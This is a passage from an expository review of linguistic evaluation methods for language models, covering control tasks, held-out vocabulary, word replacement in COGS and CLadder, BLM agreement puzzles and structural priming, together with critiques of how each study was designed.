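Control tasks have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve them. It stores the label of every word in the training data and gives any other word the most common label. Its accuracy is

1 − (share of test words not seen in training) × (share of labels other than the most common one)

If 5 per cent of the test words are new and 85 per cent of the labels differ from the most common one, the table scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.85, or about 96 per cent. A control task is therefore much simpler than most questions about grammar, where a word's label can change from sentence to sentence.

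The control score depends on the language model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. Hewitt and Liang found a smaller difference between two layers of ELMo, where the same linear probe scored 71.2 on the control task with the first layer and 65.2 with the second. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the vectors identify words very clearly, which they can do while also representing grammar.

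Researchers still use the method despite these problems. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to parts of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, presents selectivity as a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the property of interest.

A similar control could be used for agreement puzzles. Each noun form would be randomly labeled A or B, and these labels would replace singular and plural in the puzzles' pattern. If a network solved these puzzles nearly as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones would be weak evidence that it had learned grammar.

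### Words that pretraining has already exposed

A held-out vocabulary, or lexical split, prevents lexical memorisation rather than measuring it. The random split of the French puzzles did not provide this protection. Even with a lexical split, similar words may still help the probe, since a label learned for *computers* may also work for *laptops*. The split also does not control what the language model learned about the test words before the probe's training began.

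*Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) examines this last problem with COGS, a benchmark in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas. The COGS training data contains *hedgehog* only once, as part of a subject, and the test uses it as part of an object. This is a real challenge for a model trained only on COGS, but T5, which Google pretrained on a trillion tokens, must have seen *hedgehog* in both positions many times.

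Kim and colleagues therefore replaced the restricted words, either with invented spellings such as *bahufowu* or with new tokens that had new vectors. They checked that the invented spellings did not occur in T5's pretraining text. T5's overall accuracy fell from 83 per cent to between 64 and 69 per cent with the invented spellings, and to 32 or 6 per cent with the new vectors, depending on how they initialised the vectors. They concluded that earlier studies had substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalise. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) confirms that replacing the words sharply lowers the scores of pretrained models but not of models without pretraining.

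An additional test by Kim and colleagues shows how much of the fall comes from unfamiliar words alone. It uses the new words in new sentences but in their old role, so *hedgehog* or its replacement remains part of the subject. COGS tasks vary greatly in difficulty, and Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, argue that this reflects deep properties of the tasks. The next table leaves out the tasks that involve new sentence structures:

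| Restricted words in T5 | Accuracy in a new role | Accuracy in the old role |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 96.3 | 97.3 |
| Invented spellings (four kinds) | 74.0 to 79.8 | 69.9 to 78.3 |
| New vectors, random initial values | 36.8 | 79.3 |
| New vectors, average of existing ones | 7.0 | 37.9 |

With invented spellings, T5 did no worse in the new role than in the old one. Its entire drop in performance compared with real words could therefore come from difficulty processing an unfamiliar word, rather than difficulty moving it from subject to object. With random new vectors, T5 did about as well in the old role as it did with invented spellings, but far worse in the new role, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain this result.

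Even so, T5 probably represented subjects and objects in some general way. A small T5 without any pretraining scored 87.4 per cent in the new role with random vectors, while the fully pretrained small T5 scored 32.6. The pretrained layers had probably adapted to certain kinds of vectors and handled the new ones badly, much as random vectors failed for Goodale and Mascarenhas. This is more likely than pretraining having destroyed an ability that the network could learn from COGS alone.

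Exposure can also be partial. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues tested models that match images with text. They grouped test items by whether the models had seen all, some or none of the relevant pairings in training, such as a colour with an object. Accuracy fell steadily from the first group to the last. These groups resemble the three BLM levels, but they differ in their overlap with training, while the BLM levels differ in the words within an item.

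### Does varied vocabulary reveal a lack of abstract syntax?

In August 2026, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues reported in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* that structural probes do worse on grammatical relations that involve varied words. They studied 42 relations, such as the link between a verb and its object, in newspaper text. For each relation they measured the share of links that a probe recovered, then looked for properties that predict this share.

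One property is the diversity of the heads, the words on which other words depend. For verbs and their objects, the heads are the verbs. The measure takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is how often word x occurs as the head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of words x and y, from 0 to 1. If a relation has two equally common heads that are completely unlike each other, H is 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.8, H is only 0.15 bits, because swapping one for the other changes little.

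For BERT, the best fit was

share of links recovered ≈ 1.045 − 0.082H − 0.252m + 0.163s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the distance between the two words. At the same distances, one more bit of diversity lowers the predicted share by 8.2 percentage points. The formula accounts for 74 per cent of the variation between relations. Vigneaux and colleagues found the same tendency in four other models, where one bit of diversity cost between 5.6 and 7.6 points. They infer that a model's ability to identify relations depends "not on abstract syntactic properties" but on the particular words.

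#### Is it the model or the probe that struggles?

The probe alone could produce this result. It has to use a single 64-by-768 matrix for all 42 relations and every word in them. If a model represents objects a little differently after *melt* than after *believe*, the model may still use both representations well, but one matrix will fit them less accurately. The fit gets worse as the heads become more varied.

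In the French agreement puzzles, a network's score on type III nearly doubled when it had more type III puzzles to learn from, even though the BERT embeddings stayed the same. Its low initial score was therefore not due to information missing from the embeddings. Lack of data is less likely to explain the 2026 result, since those probes learned from about 800,000 links. The limits of a single linear map are a more likely explanation.

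Vigneaux and colleagues ran two checks on their result. When they measured word similarity again with BERT's own vectors, the effect of diversity barely changed (−0.081 instead of −0.082). They also probed a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled word order, and the effect became slightly positive. This suggests that the original effect does not come just from the newspaper text or the scoring method. But the probe recovered only 9 per cent of the shuffled model's links, so diversity could not have lowered that figure much. Both checks also use the same kind of probe, so neither separates the model's limitations from the probe's.

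The probe recovered 81.5 per cent of the links from BERT but 78.3 per cent from GPT-J, a much larger model from 2021. GPT-J reads from left to right, so a word's vector cannot reflect later words, which may include its head. A lower score may therefore reflect where a model stores information rather than weaker grammar.

The result is also a correlation across relations that differ in many ways. For example, the probe did poorly on links between clauses, which are more complex than the link between an article and its noun. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing only the link between verbs and their objects. They could train some probes on a few verbs and objects and others on many, with the same number of links and the same distances. If a more flexible probe then removed the difference in accuracy, the limitation would be in the linear probe. If the language model's own predictions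 also became less accurate with varied verbs, the case that its syntax depends on particular words would be stronger.

The study supports the narrower claim that linear probes recover a relation less easily when its heads are diverse. Vigneaux and colleagues note that no one has yet shown that the models use the syntactic information the probes detect.

### How do these methods compare with three-level datasets?

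With both nonsense sentences and three-level datasets, scores usually fall when word cues disappear but stay above chance. Exceptions occur where the original words were misleading, as with English *paint* verbs and English sentences that join two verbs.

Each method deals with a different kind of cue:

| Method | What it controls | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Type III puzzles | Repeated content words within an item | Sensible meaning and familiar words |
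| Nonsense made of real words | Meaning and familiar combinations of words | Knowledge of each word, plus articles and endings |
| Invented words | Meaning and knowledge of each word | Articles and endings, with unfamiliar input as a new problem |
| Control tasks | Nothing directly, but they measure how much a probe can memorise | All the original cues |
| Held-out vocabulary | Labels memorised during the probe's training | Whatever the model learned in pretraining |
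| New word vectors | Pretraining exposure to the new words | Familiar words around them, with unfamiliar input as a new problem |

Only the three-level datasets vary repetition within an item step by step, and they use ordinary sentences that should be easy for a model to process. However, they do not control for meaning, because type III puzzles also switch between topics.

Combining two of the methods would help test whether type III puzzles are much harder than type I mainly because their sentences jump between sensible topics. A nonsense type I puzzle could build all its sentences from *The gift in the origins is late*, and a nonsense type III puzzle could use different random words in each sentence, so neither would have a coherent topic. If type III were still much harder, the topic jumps could not be the main reason.

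## Do generative language models depend on repeated or familiar words?

The generative models tested so far depend to some degree on both repeated and familiar words, but most of them are small or old. In 2023, GPT-4 solved all six agreement puzzles that reused the same words, but only two of the six in which the words varied. GPT-2, from 2019, is more likely to repeat the structure of the previous sentence if the verb is also the same. Models released as late as 2025 answer questions about cause and effect less accurately when symbols replace words like *smoking*.

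A generative model writes text by predicting one token at a time. Researchers can test it without a probe, either by giving it a puzzle as a prompt or by measuring the probability it assigns to a sentence. The result reflects what the model does rather than what a separate network can extract from it.

A word is repeated if it has already occurred in the prompt, and familiar if the model saw it often in training. The nouns in a type I puzzle are both. Invented nouns would separate the two properties:

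| | Familiar nouns | Invented nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | The vase with the flower is broken. The vases with the flower are broken. | The blick with the dax is broken. The blicks with the dax are broken. |
| Varied | The vase with the flower is broken. The letters from the lawyer are late. | The blick with the dax is broken. The wugs from the fep are late. |

A model that depends on repeated words should do worse in the bottom row, and one that depends on familiar words should do worse in the right-hand column. The BLM levels differ only in how much they repeat words. Tests that replace words with symbols mainly change familiarity, because a symbol can recur as often as the word it replaces.

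### GPT-4 on agreement puzzles

Merlo (2023), in *Blackbird language matrices (BLM), a new task for rule-like generalization*, gave the puzzles to ChatGPT. The prompt listed the seven context sentences and the candidate answers, and asked for the next sentence and a step-by-step account of the hypotheses considered. GPT-3.5 could identify the subject and the attractors but never found the alternating pattern, even when Merlo all but gave it away. GPT-4, which she tested over three days in September 2023, did much better:

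| Puzzle | Right answers | Right pattern in the explanation | Effect of maximal variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 6 of 6 right in type I, 2 of 6 in type III |
| Change of state | 11 of 11 | 1 of 11 | Little difference |
| Agreement and verb tense combined | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Type III harder |

The drop in agreement is large, but it is based on only twelve puzzles. If both types were equally hard for GPT-4 and it solved eight of the twelve, those eight would include all six type I puzzles about 3 per cent of the time. Its two right answers in type III are also compatible with guessing, since choosing at random among six candidates per puzzle would get at least two right about a quarter of the time.

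The other puzzles hardly test the effect of varied words. GPT-4 got only one combined puzzle wrong, so any difference in right answers between the types is due to a single puzzle. It got every change-of-state puzzle right but identified the alternation only once. In Merlo's printed example, the sentences about a door end with *The door was closed* and *The door is open*, and those about butter end with *The butter was hard*. A solver can get the answer, *The butter is melted*, from the order of the two states without knowing that *melt* can be used with or without an agent.

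Some of the varied puzzles may also have been faulty. Merlo prints a type III agreement puzzle from a session with GPT-3.5, and two of its candidate answers fit the pattern: *The friends of the owners of the villa were sleeping on the beach* and *The lawyers of the murderers of the village will come back*. The second was probably meant to contain an agreement error, but *will* has the same form in the singular and the plural. If GPT-4's puzzles had similar faults, some of its four wrong answers may have been acceptable.

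A prompted model can also misinterpret the task. Merlo asked which sentence "could be the next sentence", and GPT-3.5 kept treating the puzzle as a story to continue. Type III sentences don't share a story, so a model that treats them this way will have more trouble with them, however well it handles agreement. For the combined puzzles, Merlo added a hint that the problem was grammatical. Giving the same hint with both types of agreement puzzle would show whether this misinterpretation contributed to the drop.

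### Newer models and a smaller change of words

Jiang and Merlo (2025), in *Analogical Structure, Minimal Contextual Cues and Contrastive Distractors*, prompted eight models released between September 2024 and May 2025 with puzzles that use verbs like *roll*. Each puzzle has two parallel halves of four sentences, for example one about a man and some dice and the other about an explorer and a mat. Each half starts with a transitive sentence, gives two hints about who acted and what was affected, such as *The player did it* and *The ball was on the floor*, and ends with an intransitive sentence. The last sentence of the second half is missing, and the model has to choose it from seven candidates, so guessing would score 0.14. In this example, the right answer is *The mat rolled into a pillow*.

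Jiang and Merlo used only types I and II, which for these verbs means one or two verbs per context. The table of scores combines the two types, so it does not show which was easier, but a statistical analysis suggests that the difference was small. The F value, which compares the variation in scores associated with a factor to random variation, was 192 for the type of puzzle, 9,285 for the arrangement of the context, 9,581 for the choice of model, and 14,125 for the number of worked examples in the prompt. Multiplying each F value by its degrees of freedom gives a rough measure of that factor's share of the explained variation. By that measure, the type of puzzle accounts for about 0.1 per cent, or 1.4 per cent if its interactions with other factors are included.

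Replacing one verb is a much smaller change than replacing every word, so this result does not contradict the GPT-4 result. No one appears to have published results for current frontier models on BLM puzzles at all three levels. GPT-4 in 2023 and the models of early 2025 are too old to indicate how today's models would perform.

Words matter in these puzzles in another way. Jiang and Merlo also removed the first half of the context or shuffled its sentences. These are the F1 scores without an instruction to reason step by step:

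| Model | Worked examples | Full context | First half removed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0 | 0.884 | 0.754 | 0.700 |
| o3 | 5 | 0.925 | 1.000 | 0.830 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0.719 | 0.707 | 0.641 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 0.883 | 0.911 | 0.871 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 0.487 | 0.912 | 0.483 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.716 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0.298 | 0.687 | 0.318 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 0.942 | 0.976 | 0.734 |

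With five worked examples, all four models did better when the first half of the context was missing, possibly because some wrong answers became easier to reject. Three of the six wrong answers, including *The man rolled in the cup* and *The dice rolled the man*, take their nouns from the first half. If the candidates stay the same when that half is removed, these nouns no longer appear in the context, and a model can reject the three answers for that reason alone. Rewriting them with nouns from the second half, the explorer and the mat, would show how much of the improvement comes from this cue.

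Without worked examples, only the first half indicates that the missing sentence should be intransitive, which may be why o3 did worse when it was removed. Jiang and Merlo write that reasoning models sometimes did better without the first half in this setting, but in their table all four reasoning models have lower average scores without it.

They also compare the prompted models with a small convolutional network trained on BERT embeddings. The network reached 0.95 after training on 100 puzzles, while o3 averaged 0.87 without worked examples. They conclude that the small network does better with far less task-specific data, but DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B roughly matched it when given five examples.

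Some of the low scores may reflect the answer format, since the models had to write out the chosen sentence and anything not among the candidates counted as an error. Llama 3.2 3B scored about 0.10 without examples, which is below chance, so it probably often failed to give a valid answer. The exact values are also uncertain, because in the error analysis o3 got only 55 per cent of answers right on the full context, far below the F1 scores in the table.

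### Structural priming

People who have just read *A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker* are more likely to say *The guest threw the pot to the lady* than *The guest threw the lady the pot*. Psychologists call this structural priming. The first sentence is the prime and the second is the target. If the effect occurs when the two sentences share no words, it is evidence that the speaker represents their structure separately from the words.

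Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, measured the same effect in language models. For a target T with structure X, they compared two primes that contain the same nouns and verb, one with structure X and one with the alternative structure Y:

priming effect = log P(T_X | P_X) − log P(T_X | P_Y)

With natural logarithms, an effect of 1 means the prime with the matching structure makes the target about 2.7 times as probable as the other prime does. The measure requires no probe or training.

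Using the same content words in both primes matters because models tend to repeat words whatever the structure. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B and other models assign higher probabilities to words that appeared earlier in the prompt, even random ones. If a noun in the prime makes the same noun in the target more probable, it does so after either prime, so most of this effect cancels out in the subtraction.

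Sinclair and colleagues first made sure that prime and target shared no nouns or verbs and were not closely related in meaning. In the large version of GPT-2, the prime with the matching structure made the target more probable in the following shares of cases, where chance would be 50 per cent:

| Target | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The nurse purchased the beer. | 60.5% |
| Passive | The beer was purchased by the nurse. | 81.0% |
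| Prepositional object | A pilot bought a pie for an attorney. | 65.4% |
| Double object | A pilot bought an attorney a pie. | 72.1% |

The passive result is the hardest to attribute to structure alone, because the passive prime and the passive target both need the word *by*, which the active prime does not contain. Repeating that word could account for part of the effect.

#### What does a repeated word add?

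Sinclair and colleagues then let the prime and target share some words, which greatly increased the priming effect. For all four structures, sharing the verb increased it more than sharing one noun or even all the nouns. The verb is in both primes, so this effect cannot come just from the verb becoming more probable. Repeating the verb must make the model more likely to reuse the structure that came with it.

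Shared function words had the largest effect for active and double-object targets, possibly because the model copies short sequences. In a double-object prime such as *The guest threw the lady the pot*, the first object is followed directly by *the*. The model can copy this sequence of a noun followed by *the* if the target also uses *the* in that position, but not if it uses *a*. Sinclair and colleagues note that in people, function words do not seem to drive structural priming.

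Repeating the whole sentence gives an upper limit for comparison. It produced a priming effect of 2.5 for active sentences and 10.1 for double-object sentences, or factors of about 12 and 24,000. None of the partial overlaps reached these limits.

Related words can strengthen priming too, as the verb does when *A bishop was beaten by a hero* follows *The chief struck the mayor*. When the prime made no sense, as in *The newspaper grabbed the pot*, the effect became negative for active and prepositional-object targets, and smaller but still positive for the other two. People, by contrast, show about as much priming from nonsensical sentences as from sensible ones. GPT-2 large therefore relied on plausible combinations of words as well as on repetition, much as BERT did with nonsense sentences that contained an attractor.

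The effect also grew steadily as the number of matching primes rose from one to five. Sinclair and colleagues take this as further evidence of structure, since the primes had little else in common. But they compared up to five matching primes with a single non-matching one, so the longer context alone could have made the target more probable. Comparing five matching primes with five non-matching ones would rule this out.

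### Priming across languages

A prime in a different language from the target shares few function words with it. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) tested seven multilingual models, five XGLM and two PolyLM, on sentences from eight experiments with bilingual people.

Their measure differs slightly from that of Sinclair and colleagues. They calculate what share of the combined probability of two competing targets goes to one of them, and compare this share after each prime. Their example uses made-up probabilities:

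| | After a double-object prime | After a prepositional prime |
|---|---|---|
| *The chef gives the swimmer a hat* | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| *The chef gives a hat to the swimmer* | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Share of the prepositional target | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The share rises from 0.60 to 0.80, so the structure has carried over. With the same numbers, Sinclair and colleagues' measure gives 0.29 for the prepositional target and 0.69 for the double-object target.

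The two measures can disagree. Suppose the probabilities after the prepositional prime were instead 0.03 for the double-object target and 0.08 for the prepositional target. The prepositional share would still rise, to 0.73. But the double-object target would be more probable after the prepositional prime than after the double-object prime, so its effect by the other measure would be −0.41. Sinclair and colleagues would call this a bias towards one kind of prime and would not accept it as evidence of structural priming.

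Michaelov and colleagues found these significant effects:

| Prime and target languages | Alternation | Models with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch to English | Double/prepositional object | 6 of 7 |
| English to Dutch | Double/prepositional object | 7 of 7 |
| Dutch to English | *The boy's scarf / the scarf of the boy* | 7 of 7 |
| Spanish to English | Active/passive | 4 of 7 |
| German to English | Double/prepositional object | 1 of 7 |
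| English to German | Double/prepositional object | 2 of 7 |
| Greek to English | Active/passive | 5 of 7 |
| Polish to English | Active/passive | 4 of 7 |

They conclude that multilingual models have grammatical representations that are shared across several languages and influence the text the models produce. The results for Greek primes fit this conclusion well, because the effect appeared in all five XGLM models, which were trained on Greek, but not in the two PolyLM models, which were not trained on it.

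The Polish and Dutch results fit the shared-grammar explanation less well. According to Michaelov and colleagues, only one of the five XGLM models had Polish and Dutch in its training data. That model showed no significant priming from Polish, while three XGLM models without Polish did. Most of the XGLM models without Dutch also showed priming from Dutch primes. Stray Polish and Dutch text in the training data may explain some of this, as may Dutch's similarity to German and English, which these models were trained on. But the models may also respond to something simpler than shared grammar, such as a preposition-like word between two nouns or the length of the prime.

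The same problem arises within a single language. All seven models showed priming from Greek to Greek, including the two PolyLM models that had no Greek in their training data. Those two are unlikely to have an abstract representation of the Greek passive, so repeated endings or function words are a more plausible explanation. A cross-language effect is therefore most convincing when it appears only in models trained on both languages, as with Greek and English.

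### Replacing *smoking* with a symbol

While priming experiments mainly test the effect of repeating words, *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) tests the effect of removing their meaning. It mainly uses CLadder, a benchmark of yes/no questions that describe a small causal system with probabilities. Yu and Zhou replaced the variable names with symbols, so *smoking* might become X₁ and *cancer* X₂, and left the numbers unchanged. A model that calculates the answer from the numbers should do equally well on both versions.

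One of their examples shows how familiar words can help. Of the patients not assigned a drug treatment, 71 per cent have low cholesterol and 48 per cent have a sister. Of those assigned the treatment, 76 per cent have low cholesterol and 8 per cent have a sister. The question is whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. In the story, the treatment presumably affects cholesterol only through having a sister. It raises the share with low cholesterol by 5 points and lowers the share with a sister by 40 points, so the estimated effect of a sister is 5 / (−40) = −0.125, and the answer is no. But a reader can answer no without calculating, because sisters do not affect cholesterol. Qwen2.5-14B answered no with a confidence of 0.99. When symbols replaced the words, it answered yes with a confidence of 0.55.

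#### The gap by type of question

CLadder has three levels of question. Observational questions ask how probable something is or what it tends to occur with, interventional questions ask what would happen if someone changed a variable, and counterfactual questions ask what would have happened otherwise. Yu and Zhou report these average accuracies, in per cent, for five open models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters:

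| Level | Question type | Original words | Symbols | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Overall probability | 50.5 | 50.4 | 0.2 |
| Observational | Correlation | 50.5 | 51.2 | −0.7 |
| Observational | Explaining away | 54.5 | 58.6 | −4.1 |
| Interventional | Average effect of a cause | 72.0 | 61.3 | 10.7 |
| Interventional | Collider bias | 58.5 | 50.8 | 7.7 |
| Interventional | Adjusting for other factors | 53.1 | 48.3 | 4.8 |
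| Counterfactual | Fully determined outcome | 60.6 | 57.7 | 2.8 |
| Counterfactual | Direct effect | 54.3 | 51.3 | 3.0 |
| Counterfactual | Indirect effect | 52.2 | 49.0 | 3.2 |
| Counterfactual | Effect on those treated | 54.2 | 52.0 | 2.1 |

Yu and Zhou argue that if symbols simply made every question harder, accuracy would also have fallen on the observational questions. But the models averaged only 50.8 per cent on these with the original words, so accuracy could hardly have fallen further, since guessing would give 50.

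The models did much better than guessing only on questions about the average effect of a cause. Replacing familiar words with symbols removed about half of their lead over guessing on these questions, compared with about a quarter on counterfactuals with a fully determined outcome. So familiar words seem to help most with questions like "does smoking cause cancer?", which a model could answer from memory. But for Qwen2.5-14B, the gap between words and symbols was only 3.1 points on these questions and 13.9 on those about adjusting for other factors.

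The gap also varied by topic. It was 21.3 points for stories about vaccines, 12.1 for stories about smoking, and −8.8 for stories about water, where the models did better with symbols. This fits the idea that models rely on prior knowledge of a subject.

#### Nonsense stories and garbled questions

CLadder also has stories with invented words. Replacing those words with symbols made almost no difference, with an average gap of −0.04 points on interventional questions. Yu and Zhou see this as confirmation that the gap on other stories comes from familiar words, since these stories had none to remove.

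This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that always gives the same answer has a gap of zero whatever the words are. Qwen2.5-7B answered no to every interventional question about the nonsense stories, and Mistral-7B answered yes to 92 per cent of them. The other three models varied their answers but scored close to chance. All five models did better than guessing on interventional questions with familiar words, which is more informative. The invented words occur as often within a question as the familiar ones would, so repetition alone did not help the models much.

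Replacing words with symbols sometimes garbled the questions. In one example, *drinking* becomes X₂ but *drink* stays as it is, so a question about people who "drink coffee" ends by asking whether "X₂ coffee" makes an alarm ring. The two forms of the word no longer match, which removes some of the repetition. In another example, X₃ stands for freckles in the description, but the final question asks about X₂, which stands for the treatment. Yu and Zhou chose these examples for their large drops in confidence, so they may not be typical. But a wrong answer to a garbled question is not evidence that a model cannot reason about causes. Counting such questions would show how much of the gap they explain.

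#### Larger models and room to reason

Yu and Zhou also tested nine larger models, from Llama 3.3 70B to DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, and two other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Original words | Symbols | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, interventional questions | 64.2 | 57.5 | 6.7 |
| CRASS | 91.6 | 62.0 | 29.6 |
| e-CARE | 81.1 | 63.0 | 18.1 |

On CLadder, the gap is nearly as large as for the small models, so size alone did not remove it. The much larger gaps on CRASS and e-CARE mean something different. CLadder questions supply the probabilities needed for the answer, but CRASS and e-CARE ask about everyday causes and effects, so answering requires knowing what the nouns refer to. Yu and Zhou replaced every noun in these two benchmarks. For example, a question might ask what would have happened if a glass had landed on a pillow instead of a stone floor. Once the glass, the pillow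 and the floor are X₁, X₂ and X₃, a model cannot work out whether the glass breaks.

Even on CLadder, most of the tests gave the models no opportunity to calculate, because Yu and Zhou took the answer from the first token, before a model could write any steps. When they asked the five small models to work through the problem in five steps, the gap fell from 7.0 to 3.8 points, but mainly because accuracy with the original words fell. Five worked examples helped Qwen2.5-14B much more, raising its accuracy with symbols to 72.2 per cent, higher than the 64.0 per cent it scored with the original words and no examples.

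DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, had a gap of 3.2 points on CLadder, about half the average of the nine larger models. This figure is uncertain because about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. Still, it suggests that part of the gap comes from making models answer immediately. A fair test of current frontier models would let them reason first and use only questions that are still clear after the symbols are substituted.
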